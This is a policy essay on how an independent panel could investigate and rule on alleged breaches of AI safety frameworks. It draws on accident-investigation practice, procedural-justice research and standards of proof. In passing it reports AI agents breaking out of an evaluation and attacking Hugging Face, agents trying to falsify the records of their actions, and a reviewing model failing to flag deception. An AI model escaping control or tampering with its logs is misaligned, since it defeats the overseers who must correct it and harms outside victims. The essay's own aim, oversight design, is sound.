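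The gap between the state count of 80 and the public count of 27 doesn't prove concealment. OpenAI may have counted every escape for the state and published only those that affected outsiders, or it may have grouped several escapes into one public incident. If so, it could show this by giving a neutral investigator the full list and the definition used for each count. The public would need only the totals and the definitions.

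Some readers on the forum LessWrong criticized the terms of access for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One objected that the researchers could answer only seven set questions. Another said the work should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. Others pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the original two days proved too short.

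The team had to use OpenAI's own models to get through so much material, and one of those models had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, the AI reviewing a transcript failed to say clearly that an agent had acted deceptively. The researchers saw no sign that it had done this on purpose, but the failure gives a losing side a strong reason to doubt the findings. Some of the agents under investigation had also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Greenblatt says the team saw no successful change to the underlying transcripts. An investigator should first check whether the transcripts have been altered, preferably using another company's model.

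### How accident investigators keep causes and blame apart

One of the LessWrong readers wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The Board investigates American aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or take away a pilot's license. Under its rules, it does not investigate in order to assign blame or liability.

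People are more candid when nobody is building a case against them. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI received the June alert and decided to let the evaluation continue. She will say more to an investigator who wants to prevent the next escape than to a lawyer looking for someone to sue.

An accident can also have causes that are nobody's fault. A prosecutor could stop after finding the engineer negligent, but an accident investigator would go on to ask why one person could let the test continue, why nobody else saw the alert, and why training had rewarded the agents for breaking out. The answers might involve several people who had each behaved reasonably.

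Congress backed this up by forbidding anyone to use the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Without that rule, an airline and the victims' families would fight over the wording of drafts, because the conclusions could decide a case worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Board's regulations do, however, let lawyers use its investigators' factual reports in court, where the judge or jury draws its own conclusions from them.

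An AI law copied word for word from this one might not have protected OpenAI in the California case, because the ban covers suits for damages and California wants civil penalties and court orders. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to extend the ban to cases brought by regulators. If they did, a regulator would have to prove the cause again at its own expense. Otherwise, developers would treat every safety investigation as the start of a prosecution.

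The Board is a small agency that can't employ an expert on every aircraft, so it relies on the companies involved for technical help. It gives party status to organizations that can supply technical experts and whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident. After an airline crash, these usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, has a right to take part.

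In investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), each party assigns specialists to working groups on subjects such as engines or maintenance records. An NTSB investigator leads each group. The specialists examine the wreckage and documents with the investigators and check the group's factual notes. Parties may later propose findings, but they take no part in the NTSB's analysis, and the Board's members vote on the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party, and party representatives agree not to release information about the investigation without permission.

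This should make the facts easier for a company to accept. A manufacturer whose engineers helped take the engine apart can't easily claim that the Board overlooked a part. It can still dispute the conclusion, but both sides will argue from the same record.

The obvious criticism is that the companies under investigation help to investigate. In the late 1990s the Board asked RAND, a research institute, to review how the Board worked. RAND warned that the parties were often the companies that victims would sue, and recommended that the Board draw more on independent experts. Even if a party's engineers don't lie, they know which questions would hurt their employer and have no reason to raise them. They also learn early what the evidence shows, which helps their employer prepare for a lawsuit. The victims' families get briefings but have no seat in the working groups.

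The Board can at least punish a party that abuses its position. In June 2024, while the Board was investigating why a panel had blown out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, Boeing gave journalists information about the case without permission. The Board cut off Boeing's access to the investigative material. METR has no comparable sanction. If OpenAI breaks an agreement, METR can complain or withdraw, and withdrawing would leave the public knowing even less.

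An AI investigation board could adopt the party system with two changes. The board would set the scope and length of the investigation, whereas OpenAI set both for METR. It would also admit a technical expert chosen by the accusers. OpenAI and Hugging Face would qualify as parties under the aviation test, but the Midas Project would not, since none of its products or activities played a part in the attack. The accusers' expert would raise questions that the company's engineers might avoid.

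The board would also need control of the physical evidence, just as the NTSB takes custody of the wreckage after a crash. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that did most of the damage, and the METR team could not run it. Securing a dangerous model this way is sensible, but it prevents anyone from testing whether the model would repeat its actions. A law could require the developer to preserve the model and let investigators run it in a secure environment.

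METR had asked for this kind of access before its investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behavior. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested a narrower one to establish the basic facts sooner. A panel that must rule before a model's release would have to rely on the narrower investigation and reopen the case if the full one contradicted it.

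### Evidence that the losing side can't read

Investigators of AI safety violations face more secrecy than aviation investigators do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety evidence. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

Redactions made for safety and redactions made to protect a commercial advantage call for different treatment. A way to defeat a model's safeguards may stay dangerous for years, while a training method that rivals will copy or overtake within a year could be published after a delay. If a developer gives one blanket reason for all its redactions, no one can tell which should expire.

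The NTSB's governing law contains two useful ideas. The Board may not publish a cockpit recording, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts, so the public learns about the relevant conversation without hearing the pilots' voices. The Board can also reveal a trade secret when safety requires it. It first gives the owner a chance to object, but the owner cannot veto the disclosure.

A panel has three main ways to use evidence it can't publish. The simplest is a confidential annex. The panel publishes its ruling and puts the sensitive facts in a separate document for the parties and any court that hears an appeal. This works well when the accuser is a regulator, since officials already handle company secrets, but badly when the accuser is an advocacy group or a competitor, because the developer will not want either to read the annex.

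A second way is to let the complainant's outside lawyers and experts read the evidence if they promise not to share it, even with their client. American courts often do this when competitors sue each other over trade secrets. It gives the complainant someone who can cross-examine the developer's account. But a complainant who loses may hear from her own lawyer that the evidence was convincing and that he can't tell her what it was. Her supporters then have to rely on her trust in a lawyer who can't explain his reasons. The developer will also worry that an expert will use what he has read in later work, and may demand that he not work for a competitor for a year or two.

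The third way is to have a neutral reader see everything and tell the public whether the published version is fair. METR has done the most to develop this role. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR could therefore see exactly what the public would miss.

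A neutral reader should be explicitly required to judge whether evidence was left out for good reason. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a later review of a different report, METR found that Anthropic had relied substantially on evidence it did not publish, including a survey of its own staff. METR wrote that it had not considered whether leaving this material out was appropriate. A complainant would have learned that secret evidence existed, but not whether Anthropic had a good reason to keep it secret.

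### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its own models, was a serious test of the neutral-reader method. METR published three documents about the company in October and November, one written with limited access and two with much more.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made only small wording changes and clarifications, along with a methodological improvement.

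Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They could not publish the examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, but they could say that those examples made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A neutral reader can help people who will never see the secret evidence by telling them whether it strengthens or weakens the public case.

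METR had much more access for its next project, a study of how much faster Anthropic's research had become. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but again used free computing credits.

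METR's extra access led to a better-informed judgment that readers were less able to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

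A table like that would be useful in any ruling, because it shows the losing side how much of the case rests on evidence it can't see and lets an appeal body go straight to that evidence. It can't replace the evidence, though, and here the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff were uncertain how to fit it together. People can reasonably accept a neutral reader's word on whether a number is in a file, but they have much less reason to accept it on what a disputed pattern means.

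As part of the same project, METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said in August about one of its warning thresholds, for AI speeding up AI research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

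Nobody could have discovered that difference from the public text. The published sentence was defensible, but it made the company sound surer than it was. A panel could prevent this by requiring any company that publishes a conclusion but withholds the supporting evidence to publish its uncertainty too. A competitor would learn much less from a range than from the data behind it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff members who investigated the Hugging Face attack, raises a deeper objection to relying on neutral readers. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check secret accounts because everyone agrees what a correct account looks like. AI evaluators have no such agreed standard, so a private verdict depends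 largely on the evaluator's personal judgment, and other researchers can't correct it.

Her argument is strong for questions about a model's intentions but weaker for many questions about breach, such as whether a company ran a test before the date it promised. A panel could therefore accept one neutral reader on plain facts and require at least two on contested interpretations, with the complainant choosing one of them and each publishing a separate opinion. If the readers agreed and the complainant lost, a reader it had chosen would have supported the finding. If they disagreed, the public would at least learn that the evidence allowed more than one reading.

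### Who loses when nobody can measure the danger

Sometimes a panel sees all the evidence and still can't establish the facts. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could have depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admitted it had no robust tests for. The result would then depend on the burden of proof, which determines which side must prove its case, and the standard of proof, which determines how convincingly. In most American civil cases, including California's against OpenAI, the accuser must show that its claim is more likely true than not.

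METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on a benchmark index at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose a framework required a new safeguard once that rate had doubled. (Anthropic's actual threshold instead concerns how much AI speeds up research.) If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 40%. The table shows who would lose under four rules.

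| What the rule requires | Evidence puts the chance at 40% | No usable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complainant shows it is more likely than not that the model crossed the line | Complainant loses | Complainant loses |
| Complainant shows this clearly and convincingly, say with 75% confidence | Complainant loses | Complainant loses |
| Developer shows it is more likely than not that the model stayed below the line | Complainant loses | Developer loses |
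| Developer shows that a crossing is unlikely, say below 10% | Developer loses | Developer loses |

If there is a 40% chance that a developer crossed the line, it wins under a "more likely than not" standard even if it has the burden of proof, because it can show a 60% chance that it didn't. Moving the burden from the complainant to the developer matters when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. When there is some evidence, the standard usually matters more, and people who argue that developers should have to prove safety often mean that developers should have to meet a high standard of proof.

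The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the cost of a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, H the harm from leaving out a necessary one, and p the chance that the model crossed the line. Requiring the safeguard is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds the expected waste:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H)

If an unnecessary safeguard costs $10 million and a missing one would cause $90 million of harm, the panel should require the safeguard whenever the chance that it is needed is above 10%. At 40%, requiring it would prevent $36 million of expected harm and waste an expected $6 million. If the two amounts were equal, the threshold would be 50%, the ordinary civil standard.

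A developer that lost under a 10% rule would say, with some justification, that the panel had made up the $90 million, because nobody knows what a loss of control would cost. A legislature or the framework itself should therefore set the standard before any dispute, just as it should define the commitment in advance.

Some frameworks already set a standard of proof without saying so. OpenAI set itself a very demanding one when it assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had any cyber capability it could not rule out. It did not apply that standard to long-range autonomy. If a framework doesn't justify such a difference, a panel has a good reason to apply the stricter standard to both capabilities, since the developer chose it and can't claim it is impossible to meet.

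Using different standards of proof for future safeguards and past breaches would make a loss easier to accept. A panel could order a safeguard when the chance of danger is above 10%, but find a breach only when the developer more likely than not committed one. If the panel put both chances at 40%, it would order the safeguard but not find a breach. Each side would lose something, but the developer would not have to admit to a violation that probably never happened.

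The panel must also decide whether to judge the developer on the evidence it offered or on everything available. METR faced this choice with an earlier Anthropic report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests, but found that the report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". On these facts, Anthropic would win if the framework promised only that the model would be safe, but lose if it promised an adequate assessment. A panel that explained this distinction would spare the company headlines about a dangerous model.

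Placing the whole burden of proof on the complainant rewards developers for not testing their models well. A developer that never builds a good test for autonomy can't lose a dispute about autonomy, while a rival that builds a better one may produce the evidence used against it. The problem is growing as models outpace the tests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, so models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

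It would be unfair to require the developer to rule out every danger, because nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, particularly when some models can recognize a test. Developers would have to apply every safeguard to every strong model, which would make the thresholds in their frameworks meaningless. Some critics might welcome that, but developers would rightly object that the panel had rewritten their promises.

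Shifting the burden of proof between the parties avoids both problems. The complainant would first give a credible reason to think the model crossed the line, such as an outside benchmark. The developer would then have to produce its test records and show that it had used the best methods available at the time. If it did, the panel would weigh all the evidence by the agreed standard. If the developer had run no serious test, it would lose on that point.

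The same approach works for records that a developer refuses to hand over. California law already lets a court infer that evidence would have hurt the side that deliberately suppressed it. If the state proves its allegations about the subpoenas, the judge could draw that inference about the missing incident details. A panel should do so only when the developer has refused every protected way of showing the evidence, because a company that opens its files to a neutral reader hasn't suppressed them, even if the public never sees them.

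## Hearing the accused developer and its accusers

Once a panel has the evidence, it must decide who presents it and how much say each side gets. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began the experimental study of fair procedure in the 1970s. They distinguished decision control, a party's power over the result, from process control, its power over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears.

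Two companies bargaining over a contract control both the process and the decision. In mediation, the parties still make the decision, but a third party runs part of the discussion. In an American trial, the parties give up the decision but keep most of their control over the process, because their own lawyers find and present the evidence. In what Thibaut and Walker called an inquisitorial procedure, an investigator gathers the evidence and decides the case, so the parties control neither.

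A developer in front of a safety panel no longer controls the decision, but the panel can choose how much of the process the developer and its accusers control.

### What people on trial prefer

In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, described in Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of their book, students stood trial for business espionage in a mock case. The experimenters led some students to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each student then went through either an adversarial or an investigator-led trial and was found guilty or not guilty. Both the students on trial and those watching preferred the adversarial version. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), people in this research thought a procedure that let them argue their case was fairer, even when they got a poor result.

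Another experiment separately varied whether there were two lawyers or one, whether the lawyer worked for the client or the court, and whether the client chose the lawyer. Each change toward an adversarial trial made the people on trial more satisfied, by about the same amount. Observers cared only about having two lawyers. The Midas Project would therefore probably want to choose its own lawyer, while newspaper readers may be content if somebody argues against the developer.

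The researchers also compared an active judge with a passive one, expecting an active judge to make people feel they had less control. The judge's role made no difference to how just the trial seemed, so a panel can probably question both sides closely without seeming less fair.

People's preferences among procedures also depend on how strong their case is. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, describe an earlier study in which some students knew the evidence favored them, some knew it was against them, and some didn't know. All three groups liked the adversarial procedure best, but students with weak evidence wanted more than the others to limit the third party's control. Those who didn't know preferred procedures that they thought would help the weaker side and that let both sides present their case. This is a good reason to agree on the procedure before any complaint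 arrives, because a developer facing a complaint will know how damaging its files are.

Diamond and Zeisel doubted that the experiments showed adversarial trials to be better. The participants were students, and the investigator-led trial was close to a parody, with a judge who learned about the case only by questioning the parties and stopped when he had heard enough. In real European courts, lawyers suggest evidence and can ask their own questions after the judge has finished. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* cites a later study in which Dutch participants thought the investigator-led procedure was fairer, and another in which people thought the two procedures equally fair if they believed officials applied them reasonably. MacCoun reports that people rate investigator-led procedures more highly when they get a chance to speak. Rulings by an investigator who takes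 requests from both sides might therefore be almost as acceptable as rulings from an adversarial trial.

### Facts for investigators, conflicts for advocates

In 1978 Thibaut and Walker proposed matching the procedure to the dispute. When scientists disagree about a measurement, everybody gains from the right answer, so an investigator should look for it. When one side's gain is the other's loss, people mainly want a fair division, so advocates should argue for each side. Thibaut and Walker put all lawsuits in this second group. For the rare dispute that involves both a question of fact and a conflict of interest, they suggested that an investigator settle the facts before advocates argue about the rest.

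They trusted investigators with facts partly because of experimental evidence. In a study that Sevier describes, people playing a client's lawyer passed on almost none of the unfavorable facts they had found, while people playing a neutral investigator passed on favorable and unfavorable facts in nearly equal proportions. A developer's lawyers would have the same incentive to withhold a damaging test log, and a complainant can't search the company's servers for it.

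But relying on an investigator can also mislead a panel by letting earlier cases sway it more. Thibaut and Walker had some participants first read about cases in which similar conduct had mostly been illegal. All participants then heard 50 facts about a new case, half of them favorable to the accused. The earlier cases swayed people more when one person presented all the facts than when a prosecutor and a defender each presented half. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people listen more critically to a presenter they expect to be biased. A standing AI panel would have the same problem, because it would hear about the same few developers repeatedly.

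The division between truth and interest, which MacCoun calls a tidy dichotomy that seems difficult to sustain in practice, is hard to maintain in an AI case. Even on a seemingly scientific question, such as whether a model can act alone for days, the true answer may keep the developer's product off the market at the time of the ruling, though the developer needs to know it in the long run. Which facts matter also depends on how the panel reads the developer's commitment. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the model's autonomy was decisive on OpenAI's reading and irrelevant on the Midas Project's, so an investigator would not have known whether to spend a month testing it.

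The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed something similar in 1967, a "science court" to settle the factual side of policy disputes, and a task force under President Ford considered it. At a public hearing in 1976, critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the politics, and some objected that it was unscientific to give scientific disputes a final answer. The Carter administration lost interest before anyone tried the idea on a real case.

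Thibaut and Walker's distinction between truth and justice can still help a designer understand public opinion. In three experiments, Sevier found that people care more about truth when the question is who committed a murder, and more about justice when it is whether someone behaved reasonably. They also see deciding guilt as mainly about truth and deciding punishment as mainly about justice. People were more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision when its procedure suited the dispute. The participants were onlookers, so the results are better evidence about the public than about a developer that has lost.

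A safety panel probably works best when a neutral investigator collects the evidence and two opposing sides present it. This should keep damaging logs from disappearing and make the panel less likely to rely on its memory of earlier cases. Each side could ask the investigator for particular records or tests, and would get a written reason for any refusal. If the sides disagree about what a rule means, and the answer determines which facts matter, the panel should settle the meaning before anyone begins expensive tests.

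### Speaking after the decision

Thibaut and Walker thought people valued process control because it improved their chance of a good result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990 by giving some students a chance to speak that could not affect anything. As MacCoun describes it, the experimenter set how much work each student had to do. One group had no say. Another heard a tentative, demanding schedule, gave their opinions, and got a schedule closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that his decision was final but that he would welcome their comments. He listened and calmly repeated the decision.

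Students who spoke before the decision thought the process was fairest. Those who spoke afterward still thought the process was fairer, and felt they had more control, than those who never spoke, even though the experimenter had told them they couldn't change anything. The students who spoke before the decision also got an easier schedule, so the timing of their comments may not explain all of their higher ratings.

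People may not need to speak to think a process is fair. The thesis *Action or opportunity* reports an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the process was, but speaking did not. A panel should therefore offer a hearing to everyone with a stake in the case, but it needn't press anybody to attend.

A hearing can also give the losing side false hope before the ruling. For *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (2014), Hildreth, Moore and Blader asked 129 students to list unusual uses for a cardboard box. The students were told that the most creative half would win $5. Some could explain in writing why their ideas were creative, while others wrote about their hometown. Those who could make their case were more confident of winning, although everyone in their group had the same opportunity and only half could win.

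A second experiment, with 355 people, distinguished between those who knew they had missed a chance to make their case and those who had never heard of one. Before learning the result, people who made their case rated the fairness of the process at 6.58 on an eight-point scale, compared with 6.28 for those who had never heard of the chance and 6.09 for those who knew they had missed it. Higher hopes did not explain the difference. Feeling valued by the experimenter explained the gap between people who made their case and those who knew they had missed the chance, but not the gap with those who had never heard of it.

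The participants then learned whether they had won. Winners rated the whole experience at 6.17 and losers at 5.51, a gap about twice as large as the one between people with and without a say. Hildreth and colleagues warn that organizations shouldn't expect symbolic consultation to pacify people, because it raises hopes that the organization then disappoints. Their results don't fully support this, since losers who had made their case still reacted somewhat better than losers who had not. But the prizes were small, and a watchdog that has spent six months preparing a complaint has much more to be disappointed about.

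There is better evidence that having a say can backfire when people lose and then learn that others also think the result unfair. In the 1970s Robert Folger and his colleagues found that people in this position could be angrier than people who had never had a say. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. A losing complainant's supporters would quickly tell it that the ruling was unfair.

Real disputes also suggest that influence matters. Shapiro and Brett (1993), in *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, studied 158 coal miners whose grievances went to mediation or arbitration. How the third party ran the procedure was a key factor in whether miners thought it fair. A sense of control over the result also played a part, except among miners who won. The Australian nursing homes that improved were those whose directors felt their views had influenced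 the inspectors. A panel can give the losing side some evidence of influence by showing it a draft and correcting its errors.

### When a hearing pacifies people who are right

If people feel better after a hearing that can't change anything, an institution can offer hearings instead of justice. MacCoun, who has long studied the benefits of fair procedure, gives a troubling example. A colleague of his watched a judge and several lawyers work out a settlement of an injury claim without their clients. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would refuse it because she wanted a proper hearing. So the judge dressed for court and had her testify from the witness stand, with nobody else in the room. After telling her story, she accepted the settlement.

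Nothing she said could have affected the settlement, though it may have been a good one and the judge may have done her a kindness. An insurance executive later asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims. MacCoun compares this to a practice the sociologist Erving Goffman described in 1952, in which swindlers leave someone behind to console the victim so that he goes home quietly.

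New Jersey's arbitration program shows why banning hearings would be the wrong response. Many litigants there chose a hearing over a private settlement because they wanted to tell their side, and MacCoun describes them as "voting with their feet". It would be condescending to refuse them a hearing because they might find it too satisfying.

Researchers have also found that a good procedure doesn't always make a bad result seem fair. In an experiment by Skitka and Houston that MacCoun cites, participants judged a verdict partly by the fairness of the trial when they didn't know whether the defendant was guilty. When they had independent evidence that he was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however good the trial was. In other experiments, having a say mattered less to people who knew what others had received.

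Unfortunately, AI safety looks more like the ambiguous trial. Most complainants can't check for themselves whether a model could escape its developer's control, which is when courtesy is most persuasive. Tom Tyler answers such worries by saying that his research describes why people defer to authorities, not whether they should. That is a reasonable description of his work, but it doesn't help a panel that wants to deserve acceptance.

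MacCoun makes a more useful suggestion, which is to check whether the procedures people value affect the results. A safety panel could do this by recording every request for evidence and every comment on a draft, and whether each one changed anything. If the panel has heard 30 complaints and never altered a finding after a complainant spoke, future complainants should know that before they spend money on a hearing. The panel would have to explain a low rate of changes, but a low rate wouldn't prove that the hearings were a sham, since the drafts might have been right.

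### Who may speak against the developer

American federal courts generally hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury of their own. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the Sierra Club could not sue merely because it cared about the environment. A safety panel with that rule would hear almost no accusers, because a developer can break its framework without injuring anyone. European environmental law offers a better model. Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998, environmental groups that meet certain national requirements count as having enough of an interest to challenge some government decisions.

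A watchdog such as the Midas Project should be able to become a full party if it names the commitment at issue and the conduct it objects to, says who funds it, and accepts the rules on secret evidence. It would then have the same rights as the developer to request evidence, speak at the hearing and correct the draft. If several groups complain about the same conduct, the panel should ask them to choose one to lead and let the others add short written statements, so that the developer doesn't have to answer the same accusation repeatedly.

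A watchdog doesn't represent the public just because it is a party to the case. Nobody elected the Midas Project, and people who are worried about AI disagree about what developers should do. California has an office whose lawyers represent customers when utilities ask to raise their prices, and a similar public advocate could appear before a safety panel. The advocate could bring a case that no group could afford, or tell the panel that a watchdog's demands would hurt ordinary users. Since observers in Thibaut and Walker's research cared mainly about having two lawyers, a public advocate might be enough to satisfy onlookers, but the watchdog would still want its own lawyer.

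The companies and people harmed by an incident need a different kind of hearing. Hugging Face may have no opinion on how to read OpenAI's framework, but it can explain how the attack harmed it and what it still doesn't know. MacCoun cites research finding that patients who sued their doctors wanted honesty, recognition of how badly they had suffered, and assurances that someone had learned from what happened. They considered fewer than 15% of the explanations they received satisfactory. Letting those harmed question the developer at the hearing might do more for them than a larger penalty.

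Taking part in a hearing costs money that small groups don't have. California's utilities regulator can order payment of a group's costs if the group contributed substantially to a decision. A safety panel could cover these costs from the common fund that pays its own members. It could also pay complainants who lost but raised a serious question, since paying only the winners would give losing groups one more reason to resent the ruling.

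### Lawyers and the people who have to comply

In New Jersey, MacCoun and his colleagues found that lawyers thought the arbitration hearings were fairer than their clients did. Lawyers see many hearings and may compare a mediocre one with something worse, while the client has only this one. A panel that asks the lawyers how the hearing went will therefore probably get too favorable an answer.

The hearing should include the executive who approved the release and at least one engineer who worked on the tests, and both should speak for themselves. The executive, not the developer's lawyers, will decide whether to comply with the ruling, and the engineer will have to carry it out. If only the lawyers attend, the developer's managers will learn about the case from a memo by the people who lost it.

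Developers may resist letting their engineers speak to the panel, because anything an engineer says could be used in a lawsuit. The panel could let a lawyer sit beside her and object to questions, and limit her evidence to the tests she worked on. Some companies will still prefer to send only lawyers. The panel shouldn't punish them for this, but it should make clear that it offered their people the chance to speak.

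Companies that appear repeatedly have another advantage. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that "repeat players", such as insurance companies, do well in court partly because they can plan beyond the current case. They settle cases that might produce an unfavorable rule and fight those that might produce a favorable one. A developer could avoid an unfavorable rule by publishing a missing assessment the day before a hearing and asking the panel to drop the complaint. The complainant might be happy with that, but the question of what the commitment requires would come up again at the next release, so the panel should be able to answer it even after the parties have settled.

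### A 60-day timetable

Participants need to know when to speak and what to speak about. The timetable below suits an accusation that a developer has broken its framework, where most of the evidence is in documents.

| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice | The panel sends both sides the exact allegation |
| By 5 | Call | A member of the panel's staff phones each side |
| 14 | Written answer | The developer admits or disputes each point and lists its records |
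| 21 | Reply | The complainant responds, and both sides make their final requests for evidence |
| 35 | Hearing | Both sides argue and answer questions, usually for one day |
| 45 | Draft findings | Both sides receive the same draft |
| 52 | Corrections | Each side points out errors and sees the other's comments |
| 60 | Final decision | The panel rules and lists what it changed |

The notice should quote the sentence the developer allegedly broke, identify the version of the document and give the date of the conduct. For the September complaint against OpenAI, the notice could say that the company's Governance Framework promises details of its loss-of-control assessments when a model launches, and that OpenAI allegedly launched GPT-6 Astra without them. It should add that the panel is not deciding whether Astra is safe. A notice this specific lets the developer prepare a proper defense,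 and neither side can later claim that the case was about something else.

The early phone call comes from a Dutch government program described in *On the Role of Perceived Procedural Justice in Citizens’ Reactions to Government Decisions* (Van den Bos, van der Velden and Lind, 2014). Officials phoned people who had filed an objection or were about to get bad news, preferably within two to ten days, and asked what the problem was and how best to deal with it. In several hundred cases, people who felt that the official had treated them fairly were more satisfied with the result and trusted the government more. The link was stronger when the decision was unfavorable. These are correlations, and a person who objects to a Dutch municipality's decision is in a very different position from OpenAI. But a call costs almost nothing and might show that the parties disagree about less than they thought.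 A staff member who will not vote on the case should make the call and send both sides a note of what was said.

The developer's fourteen days to answer in writing match the ten working days that European law normally gives a company to respond before a regulator acts against it. The complainant gets only a week to reply, but it could prepare for as long as it liked before complaining. Either side should be able to get one seven-day extension without giving a reason. If the developer is still late with its records after that, the panel may assume they would have hurt its case.

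The draft ruling gives the losing side a chance to find mistakes before they become public. A party whose hopes rose at the hearing also gets about two weeks to get used to losing. The panel should accept factual corrections and evidence it overlooked, but not a second round of argument. It should also limit who sees the draft, because news of a ruling against a company such as Google could move its share price.

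This step needs a firm deadline. British public inquiries also warn people before publishing criticism of them. The inquiry into the Iraq war finished its public hearings in 2011 but did not report until 2016, and Members of Parliament blamed some of the delay on its exchanges with the people it planned to criticize. If a safety panel took that long, the model would be obsolete before the ruling came out. Even 60 days is slow for a company that released three models between June and September.

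An incident such as the Hugging Face attack needs more time, because investigators have to work out what happened before anyone can argue about it. The panel could pause the timetable after day 21, for up to perhaps four months, and resume it when both sides have the investigators' factual report.

If a model already in use may be dangerous, the panel should be able to order a temporary safeguard on the first day and hear the developer within a week. The students in the 1990 experiment thought speaking after a decision was less fair than speaking before it, so the panel should say from the start that it may withdraw the order, and should have different members hear the developer's challenge.

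## Giving reasons and publishing the ruling

On day 60 the panel has a decision and must choose how much of its deliberation to show. It could deliberate in public, as Britain's food safety regulator does by showing committee meetings live, which political scientists call transparency in process. Or it could deliberate in private and publish its reasons afterward, which they call transparency in rationale. People who call for an "open" panel may want either. The experiments mostly favor published reasons, and in several of them more openness made people think worse of a decision or of whoever made it.

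### Minutes or reasons

De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014), in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, had people read about a school that was adopting new rules of conduct. Some read the reasons for the rules, and others read how the decision-makers had discussed them. Careful reasons raised acceptance even though the school had decided behind closed doors. Showing the discussion raised acceptance further only when it came close to an ideal of respectful, rational debate. According to the working-paper version, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), people became more accepting of the process, which isn't quite the same as accepting the new rules.

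Real panels will rarely deliberate that well. Their members will misread logs, change their minds and lose patience. An audience could make their deliberation worse. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) suggests that people who decide in public may feel pressure to conform.

Publishing more information can lower people's opinion of the institution that publishes it. Grimmelikhuijsen (2009), in *Transparency of local public decision-making*, randomly divided 156 people into three groups and gave each group a different amount of information about a local council. He reports in *Transparency of public decision-making* (2010) that people who saw more of the council's minutes judged it more negatively.

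Openness seems riskiest when lives are at stake. De Fine Licht's thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, used five scenario experiments and found that transparency could lower acceptance, most notably in decisions about life and death. In one of the five, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), 1,032 participants read about either culture and leisure or traffic safety, and the effect of transparency on acceptance differed between the two. A traffic authority that fully explains a decision may have to admit that it weighed deaths against money. A safety panel may likewise have to admit that it weighed the cost of a safeguard against the harm it might prevent. The panel should publish that comparison anyway, because it is the real reason for the ruling, but it shouldn't expect the public to like it.

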